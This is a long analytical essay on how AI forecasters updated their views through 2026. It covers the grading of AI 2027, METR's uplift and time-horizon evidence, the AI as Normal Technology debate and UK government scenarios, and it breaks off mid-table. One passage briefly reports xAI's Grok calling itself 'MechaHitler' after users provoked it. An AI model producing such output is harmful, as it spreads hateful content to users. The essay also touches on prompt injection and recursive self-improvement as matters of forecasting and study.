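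The time horizon has two grades because the group plotted its forecast incorrectly. The graph it shared in 2025 did not show a typical run of its model, which the group conceded after a critic who writes as titotal pointed it out. When GPT-5 appeared, a forum commenter had argued against the scenario using a four-hour threshold taken from that mistaken curve. Compared with a typical run in which coding is fully automated in March 2027, horizons in 2025 were on schedule.

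Being on time in 2025 was weak support for the scenario, though, because most of that curve's rise comes later. A forecaster who expected steady growth would have predicted much the same horizons for 2025 as the scenario did. The two forecasts differ widely for 2026, when the scenario's curve climbs to a horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at 80 percent success by the end of the year. The longest horizon measured at that success rate was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, so matching the curve required more than six doublings by the end of the year.

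The curve puts the time horizon at 80 percent success at 120 hours by the end of December 2026, and the most capable measured models will almost certainly fall short. METR's November figure was only about a working week, and that was for 50 percent success. Horizons at 80 percent are always shorter.

Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly gave themselves good marks on the qualitative predictions. AI agents that book trips and order food arrived but attracted few users, as predicted, while coding agents spread quickly. They marked themselves down for giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, since the real lead was two months at most. On safety, they had predicted no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but that July xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They left open whether this counted as a failure, because users had partly provoked Grok and a footnote had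 excluded provoked behaviour.

### METR's productivity trial and the uplift estimate

The grade for AI's speed-up of software research was low because the group had learned that its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario was too high.

Part of the evidence was a randomised controlled trial that METR ran in 2025. It measured how long open-source developers took to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI coding tools and when they couldn't. Developers took longer when they could use AI, so the measured coding uplift was below 1. A reader of the February grading also concluded from the trial that developers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up are poor evidence.

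Most other evidence consists of such reports. In a survey around the beginning of 2026, the median estimate of coding uplift among Anthropic's technical staff was 2, and individual estimates published with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30 percent to a 700 percent speed-up. A later METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Even a true coding uplift of 2 would speed up software research as a whole by much less, since researchers also have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

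After lowering its estimate for early 2025, the group put the speed-up at the end of the year roughly where the scenario had put it at the beginning. On the scenario's scale, that amounts to almost no progress in eight months, but it reflects an error about the starting point and doesn't show that the speed-up grew slowly. If the speed-up starts late and then grows at the planned rate, every later milestone is late by the same amount. Multiplying the whole schedule by a low pace would predict a much longer delay. In August 2026 the group acknowledged that a pace fits this measure poorly.

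### How the average and the choice of predictions affect the result

The 65 percent figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their grades. They combined the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and took the mean or median across categories, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and they are mainly uncertain about how capable AI will be for a given amount of compute.

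That is a good reason, but the choice makes a large difference to the date:

| Pace | How it arises | Months for the 32-month story | Story ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | 55 | Late 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | 49 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions, February | 43 | Late 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | 38 | Mid-2028 |
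| 70% | Low end, August | 46 | Early 2029 |
| 90% | High end, August | 36 | Spring 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the end of the story by 17 months, as much as the whole delay at the headline pace.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in its quarterly forecast update and put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase came from changes to the list of predictions rather than from faster progress. The group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because they were old. It also skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute because it had too little data, and split the speed-up of software research into one figure for public models and another for companies' internal models.

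Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring recent speed, since a score from mid-2025 is little evidence of progress a year later. But it also removed SWE-bench, one of the worst misses, which raised the overall score. Dropping the late-2025 compute predictions probably lowered it, since most of them had been accurate. To tell how much of the rise from 65 percent is real, a reader would need grades for the same list both times, or at least the result with and without the old predictions.

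The group's largest error in August was about public opinion. The scenario had predicted that AI would become more prominent in a survey of Americans' concerns, but the survey showed no change. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader objected that this impression came from talking to people who follow AI, and that the prediction was wrong in substance as well as on the chosen measure. Faulting the measure after a prediction fails resembles the excuses Tetlock collected. However, the group still counted the miss, which lowered the average pace, and one member conceded that readers with no other information should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

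The group also grades its own predictions on questions that require judgment, such as how much AI speeds up research. It has an interest in a result close to 100 percent, since a scenario nearly on schedule is more worth reading than one that has failed. But it published each prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, and its first headline figure showed events moving a third more slowly than it had forecast. Outsiders can dispute any single grade, and some did. One reader noticed that Lifland and Kokotajlo put the leading company up to two months ahead without naming it.

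The grading had little effect on the group's forecasts. In February, extrapolating the scenario at its measured pace and allowing for the slowdown in inputs gave a date of mid-2028 for full automation of coding, but Kokotajlo's own median remained 2029. In August he listed the 75 percent pace among the reasons for his new forecast and moved his date one month earlier because of it.

### Later dates in 2025, mostly from a new model

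Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough forecast dates for others to see how their views have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects these dates, with reasons where the authors remember any. The table gives the year by which each forecaster thought there was a 50 percent chance of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last three rows come from the group's later updates.

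| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: results of the model published with the scenario |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to that model; "downlift" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
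| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster time horizon growth; new models; revenue |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue trends |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | METR's report on Anthropic |

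Two of the reasons from 2025 refer to observations. "Downlift" presumably means the slowdown in METR's trial, and Kokotajlo's remark in November was about the general pace of events. The others concern arguments or models. In the AXRP interview, Lifland credits Peter Johnson and titotal with finding errors in the original forecasting model, though he rejects titotal's view that such modelling has little value. So outside critics probably contributed to the change in July.

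AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model that replaced it, is frank about this. Improvements to the modelling changed the group's views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median settings, the old model reached a "superhuman coder" in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The group attributes the five years as follows:

- about two years to AI speeding up research less before it can do all the coding
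- about one year to slower expected growth in compute and staff
- about one year to counting the compute that experiments need
- about one year to revised settings, of which 0.6 years came from 80 percent time horizons growing more slowly than predicted

Only the 0.6 years, or 12 percent of the shift, clearly came from watching a signpost. Much of the largest item came from correcting a mistake in the old model. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to full automation. The group could have corrected both errors in April 2025 without waiting for any event.

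Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model's output. In April 2025 the old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his forecast was 2030 because he suspected that the model was missing something. By the end of the year, his median for the slightly easier milestone of full coding automation was 2032. He had already allowed for errors in the model, so finding a bug in it didn't require him to move his forecast by the full five years.

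### How newspapers reported the change

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its forecasts. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The Guardian ran almost the same headline.

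The AI Futures Project replied that the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror had made substantial errors. It had never been confident that AI would reach any of the milestones in 2027. Some articles compared an old estimate of the most likely year with a new median, and some attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, when the site was using Lifland's settings.

A forecaster's most likely year and her median year can be far apart. Suppose that early in 2025 she gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving that year, 12 percent in 2026, 16 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent. If her median later moves to 2031, a reporter who compares it with 2027 will describe a four-year delay, although her median has moved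 by two years.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later by years, but got the starting dates wrong. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It added a note to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year, and made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website. Lifland thinks the title contributed to the confusion.

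### Earlier dates in 2026

When the new model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo listed what would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or accelerated, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would treat AI revenue at least quadrupling in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and only doubling as evidence for later ones. He also wanted better measurements of coding uplift. He didn't say how far each result would move his dates, so his list is less precise than a conditional forecast, but it is more than most forecasters provide.

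By April the benchmark trends had not slowed, and the forecasts moved in the direction Kokotajlo had promised. Lifland brought his median for full coding automation forward from early 2032 to mid-2030, about the same shift as Kokotajlo's eighteen months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year nine months after release.

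At least one part of the April change was based more on impression. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo had divided the time horizon that full automation would require by three. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at four months per doubling. Assuming a steady trend, roughly a third of his shift came from lowering the requirement.

He had also partly predicted the April change. In December he wrote that he had private information pointing towards earlier dates and expected to update in that direction within about three months, but he left his median unchanged. A consistent forecaster who expected to move earlier on average would have moved at once. He may have thought the information too uncertain to put into a public number, but in that case his published median was later than the one he believed.

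### A new main signpost

The group had based its dates on METR's time horizon since the scenario came out. In its August update, it gave most weight to coding uplift instead, with AI companies' revenue as a third method. The time horizon curve was about to miss the scenario's figure for the end of 2026, so the switch could look convenient.

The record doesn't support that suspicion very well, because Kokotajlo had announced the preference months before. In December 2025 he called uplift a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data", and promised to redo his estimates when a reliable uplift trend existed. In April one of the authors told a reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues' update that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better than METR's trend. The group's stated reasons didn't depend on the latest scores either. It didn't know what horizon full automation requires,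 and it found that people disagreed strongly about how sharply the curve will bend upwards.

A better objection is that the solid trend had not yet appeared. The August forecast relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, a kind of evidence that METR's trial had cast doubt on. In those surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo discounted this heavily. He put current uplift at 2, uplift at full automation at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

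If he had taken the April survey at face value, uplift minus 1 would start at 3. With the doubling time of 3.5 months that the group derived from the surveys, it would reach 19 in nine months, at the beginning of 2027. The discount for employees' optimism therefore delays that point by about sixteen months, nearly as much as Kokotajlo changed his date in April.

Kokotajlo was reassured that he got about the same date from horizon, uplift and revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group admitted that it might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland first looked at the results of a simpler uplift model.

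### The update of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic moved the group further than any other single piece of evidence had. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and calculated that it put reality five months ahead of the scenario. On this measure, progress had gone from well behind the scenario's pace to more than 100 percent of it.

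Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. This allowed a check that earlier updates hadn't. The model was a set of simulated futures, so the group could keep only the ones that matched METR's estimate and see when they produced an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary. The median was February 2027. Nobody had written down that conditional forecast in August, but the model already implied it. When the group then brought its forecast forward to 2027, it moved roughly as far as its earlier model required, which few of Tetlock's experts managed.

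The same calculation may be unreliable, because when a model gives what happens less than a 4 percent chance, the most likely explanation may be that the model is wrong, and the few simulations that matched events may be wrong too. The group looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. It also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these used Anthropic's surveys or its chart of how much research it has automated, so they shared a source with each other and with METR's report.

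In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had said they would watch for studies of how much AI speeds up research, but they had not set a threshold. They had also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. According to Lifland, around February Kokotajlo gave AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The rise from 20 percent to the November range of 35 to 65 percent implies that the evidence in between was about two to seven times as likely if AGI was coming by that date as if it wasn't.

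### What outsiders made of it

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He asked what anyone had expected METR to find. If METR's finding was predictable, the group's August forecast predicted slower progress than the evidence it already had supported. The group could answer that the same claim is stronger evidence coming from METR because METR, unlike the companies, has no reason to exaggerate.

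Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but made the opposite complaint. METR measured how fast AI is taking over AI research. Many people who think superintelligence is far off accept that AI could take over AI research soon, but think it will then struggle to improve at other work because the data for it is slow to collect. Faster research at Anthropic is about equally likely under their view and the AI Futures Project's, so it gives them no reason to change their dates for AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli also thought Anthropic's growing supply of compute for experiments probably explained some of the acceleration.

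This objection also applies to the pace method. A pace of 65 or 90 percent measures how fast events are moving relative to one scenario's timeline, and it can favour that scenario over a rival only if the rival also predicts a pace. People who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies could accept every capability score in the gradings and still reject the events the scenario predicts for 2027.

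The group updated its beliefs much more than its policy advice. In November it called for an industry-wide pause, but it had turned from prediction to recommendation earlier, when its forecast dates were further off. It published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of the policies it favours, in July 2026 and proposals for regulating American AI companies in August. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The November post asks for the pause first and then an international agreement, for which it refers readers to the July plan.

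## AI as Normal Technology: what its authors said would change their minds

METR's estimate that one company's research pace had doubled was enough to make the AI Futures Project move its dates much earlier. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such figures are a poor guide to when AI will change life outside that company. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean the effects will be small.

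### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor think progress has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives a legal example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and slower adaptation by everyone else. Different measurements suit different stages:

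| Stage | Narayanan's example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark scores, time horizons |
| Products | An AI code editor | Reliability on real tasks, coding uplift |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Hours of use, and what people use it for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Productivity, employment, changes in rules and workflows |

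Suppose that for some use of AI the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 15 years, or 25 in all. If AI makes the first stage, invention, ten times as fast, the total falls only to 23.2 years. Someone who accepts these hypothetical figures can see benchmark scores rise sharply and barely change their estimate of when the final effect will arrive.

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the same point with the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates, but the exam tests knowledge of the law much more than the skills of a practising lawyer. Such a score is about equally likely whether AI will transform legal work in three years or in thirty, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

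*AI as Normal Technology* argues that the products stage is slow because developers need to see their systems fail in real use. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours of self-play, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement needed real roads and safety limited how fast the trials could grow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes this comparison. It points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the delay may only show that today's AI needs far more data than people do. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become more data-efficient, and expects superintelligent AI to shorten the later stages too, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

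### Adoption figures that both sides claim

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both ends of that range imply that using AI makes an hour of work about 25 percent more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 percent of their working hours to raise productivity by 10 percent.

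Hours of use are therefore a much better signpost for this view than the number of users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day.

Even so, the two camps disagree about what has already happened. The guide cites a survey in which the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its writers, a doctor, thinks that figure is about right. The two studies almost certainly measured different things. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out, and Tetlock found the same when experts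 judged evidence that suited them.

The AI Futures Project also says the average user doesn't matter much. Its scenario depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI quickly. Slow adoption in hospitals is about as likely under that scenario as under Narayanan and Kapoor's, so it is weak evidence against either. Very fast adoption across the whole economy would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

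### What Narayanan told Cotra

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Narayanan (2025) looked for observations that would distinguish between their views. Cotra proposed the clearest one when she asked whether Narayanan would think differently if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He replied, "That would definitely be a big shift."

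He said that after GPT-4, people expected such assistants within a week but then ran into half a dozen barriers. These included cost, missing context, unreliability, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. He said his evaluation would change significantly if developers overcame all of these barriers within a year or two, "even for one application".

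Narayanan accepted several other tests in the same conversation:

- an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- skills that an AI learned from games carrying over to open-ended tasks
- any real-world ability, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers built almost entirely in a laboratory
- AI companies rapidly letting their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money

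The assistant was the only signpost with a date, and its threshold depended partly on whether Narayanan himself wanted to use it. The period ends this month, and he doesn't appear to have announced a verdict. His work during the period suggests that he still saw the barriers. In February 2026, the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability was lagging.

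Coding is a more awkward case for Narayanan. In a 2026 post, he accepted that AI now writes basically all the code at many companies and teams. A year earlier, people had predicted that this would make software output explode and engineers obsolete. By his account, neither happened. Teams release software moderately faster, the benefit to its users is unclear, and companies still need engineers. A critic could still use his own words to argue that coding agents are the "one application" for which the barriers fell. His best defence is the distinction he drew in 2025 between tasks where mistakes have minor consequences and tasks where they have serious ones. Engineers can test code and catch mistakes before releasing it, but a traveller may not discover a wrong booking until they reach the airport.

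The test about AI companies is also closer to being met. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim in May that its Claude model had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. In his post, Narayanan was responding to an Anthropic chart of how far the company had automated its work, which still showed zero at the highest level. He argued that people can delegate tasks to AI without automating the whole process around them. Even if AI could do every task in most office jobs, he expected people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks and so remain a bottleneck.

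The chart shows less than Cotra described, since writing code falls far short of controlling procurement. But the signpost was weak from the start. Narayanan called it "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views", yet earlier in the conversation he had predicted a gradual impact on the world "no matter what happens inside AI companies". If he is confident in that prediction, he has little reason to change his views even if what Cotra described happens.

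### The joint article with AI 2027's authors

In July 2025, Kapoor and one of *AI 2027*'s authors attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of *AI 2027*'s authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, setting out what they agreed on. They used "strong AGI" for systems that match top humans at virtually everything, but work faster and more cheaply.

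| Shared expectation | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores won't mean that the underlying work is easy to automate |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years | Fixing them will probably take much longer |
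| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | People will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |

Beyond the points in the table, both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, with people moving to new tasks as AI took over old ones. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the decade, the normal technology view would have failed or stopped being useful.

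That leaves few early signposts. Suppose a reliable assistant had a 20 percent chance of appearing by the end of 2026 if *AI 2027* was roughly right and a 2 percent chance if Narayanan and Kapoor were. Its appearance would multiply the odds in favour of *AI 2027* by ten, but its absence would lower them by only 18 percent, so a believer in *AI 2027* would learn very little from not seeing one. A perfect benchmark score would be even weaker evidence, because both sides said in advance that it might happen.

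Some of the common ground no longer holds. The article said that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. The post criticised Google for publishing neither the code nor the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. This was an update on a point where both sides had underestimated AI.

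The two camps no longer agree about 2029 either, since the AI Futures Project now gives AGI roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028. They therefore disagree about the next year, and the end of 2027 will be a far better test than anything they could find in 2025.

### Lists from outside the two camps

The joint article promised metrics for telling the two futures apart. Steve Newman, who writes about AI and commented on a draft of Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, had already proposed tracking the share of problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that AI solves instead of people. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra pointed out that this measure could stay flat while AI improved enormously. Once AI can solve a kind of problem, programmers will hand it every problem of that kind, and only the problems AI can't solve will be left on the site.

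The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made a longer list of signs for two scenarios, which he called the economic singularity and normal technology. Signs of the economic singularity included job losses across several industries, famous companies collapsing because of new AI applications, and data centres running near capacity for years. Signs of normal technology included AI that still needs human supervision, security flaws that nobody fixes, and success in coding that doesn't carry over to medicine, law or science. He trusted people who use AI at work more than benchmarks or surveys of corporate attitudes. He gave no thresholds or deadlines because he wanted readers to watch for a pattern across many signs.

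The job losses had not appeared by May 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, summarising an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, reported average economic growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Both presented this as support for the normal view of the economy, but the support is weak because *AI 2027* also expected most people to keep working until strong AGI.

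Evidence on whether AI's success spreads beyond coding is mixed. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a striking success in another field, but others can check a proof, like code, without waiting for events in the world. The result is therefore much less informative about medicine or law.

O'Reilly called Anthropic selling shares to the public before OpenAI did "a very strong normal technology signal". Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was due to do so in November 2026, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. But O'Reilly also described Anthropic's approach as a robust strategy, meaning one that would work in either scenario. A company has about the same reason to follow such a strategy whichever scenario is coming, so if his description is right, the sale is weak evidence of which one is.

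### Does the thesis fit any evidence?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone less sympathetic. This is consistent with their argument, which concerns what happens after invention, but it invites the charge that nothing could refute them. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes *AI as Normal Technology* as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Those technologies spread at different speeds and did very different kinds of good and harm, so a great many futures for AI would resemble at least one of them.

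Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, not forecasts of particular effects. On this account, benefits and harms come from using AI, so people have many chances to shape them. They call this a very weak claim, "almost tautological" to many readers, and worth making only because believers in superintelligence reject it. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

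This answers only part of the charge, because a causal account still makes some observations more likely than others. "AI as Normal Technology" implies a long delay between a new ability and its economic effects, even when the ability arrives suddenly. Narayanan's report on software engineering is evidence of such a delay, and a sudden jump in useful software would have counted against him. But "moderately" faster is vague, and nobody had specified beforehand how large an increase would have counted against the paper.

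*AI is not normal technology*, a forum essay, accepts that benchmarks mislead, that reliability lags behind ability and that careful industries adopt AI slowly, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This exposes another gap, because evidence that the change is slow can't settle how large it will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor did make two specific predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that there was no evolutionary reason for human forecasters to be near the limit of possible accuracy. They answered that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, not because of biology, and that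 trained teams with simple software can already forecast almost as well as the available information allows. They added that better AI could improve the human teams as well as the AI they are compared with. That makes the prediction hard to disprove unless someone first decides which tools the human team may use.

### Self-improvement and the authors' change of emphasis

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is the observation Narayanan and Kapoor most clearly concede would count against them. In 2025 they said it was not a crux for them, because better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. But in a footnote to the guide, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement was achieved.

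By November 2026, self-improvement had moved from a footnote to the top of their research plans. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit laboratory whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They want early warnings of AI's effects and plan to test repeatedly whether agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

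Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found something similar in October. They asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. These results are early and use only one technique for comparison. They are compatible with METR's report, since AI could double a laboratory's pace by running its researchers' experiments and still be poor at finding new ideas alone.

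Kapoor and Narayanan's policy views also shifted. The 2025 essay opposed drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence, and in May 2026 they still preferred strengthening society's defences to restricting what companies release. But in his post about the Anthropic chart, Narayanan called a closed loop of self-improvement a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. He had also told Cotra that he could see a case for some version of a pause if a trial showed that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox, and if a pause would actually keep that ability from attackers.

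There is less sign that their expectations have changed. They never attached probabilities to the thesis, so outsiders couldn't detect a small update. In *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan was still arguing that past technologies are a good guide to AI.

STABL's repeated tests could supply the dated evidence that this dispute has lacked, but Narayanan has already limited how far they could change his mind. In his post he argued that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed, and that real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He did not rely on the agents' current weaknesses at research, since developers might soon overcome them. So even if reviewers began accepting the agents' papers next year, he could still reasonably wait to see whether the papers mattered.

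## Government AI scenarios and the indicators attached to them

Governments have to write budgets and laws before anyone knows whether AI research agents matter. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of AI scenarios to help officials plan. RAND researchers have offered American officials a table of indicators, and the European Union has put a numerical threshold into law.

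### How GO-Science built its scenarios

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios quickly in 2023, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method. With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each group had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 possible combinations. The team compared the outcomes in pairs and threw out combinations that didn't make sense. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

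An expert can vote for a scenario because it is interesting without thinking it likely. Neither edition gives probabilities, so an official who sees a sign of one scenario has no published probability to update. Both editions also leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each future. This makes the scenarios harder to score, because if ministers act on a warning and prevent a harm, the absence of that harm isn't evidence that the scenario was wrong.

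GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, keeps the method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, after peer reviewers objected to combining them with how widely people use AI. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 and changes all five scenarios:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI progresses slowly but no longer fails outright |
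| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new and more hopeful scenario, takes its place |

The scores are rough. An annex puts access to AI in Slow Burn at 2, while the scenario itself puts it at 3.

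GO-Science cites developments since 2023 as its reasons for the new edition. METR's time horizon had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology companies had more than doubled their capital spending in two years, and ChatGPT had grown from roughly 200 million weekly users to 800 million. The American government had shifted its focus from safety towards growth, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model trained at a fraction of its Western rivals' costs. These are good reasons to revise, but the first edition hadn't specified how large a change in any of them would require a revision, and neither edition sets a date for the next one.

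The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the best evidence of a belief update is that AI progress in the slowest scenario is now much faster. In AI Disappoints, the slowest scenario from 2023, the AI of 2030 struggles with tasks that have several steps and usually needs close supervision. In Slow Burn, the slowest from 2026, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software and cybersecurity, and completes work that would take an experienced person days. On length of task alone, that is not far from the most advanced system in the 2023 set, which could work on one task for "several days or weeks", although that figure counts the AI's time rather than a person's, and the 2023 system was far more general.

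### The turning points for 2025

The first edition came closer to naming signposts than the second. For each scenario, GO-Science listed "key turning points in 2025", events that would help bring about that future. It had written the list by January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025. The table compares one turning point from each scenario with what happened, mostly using evidence from the 2026 edition.

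| Scenario | Turning point for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
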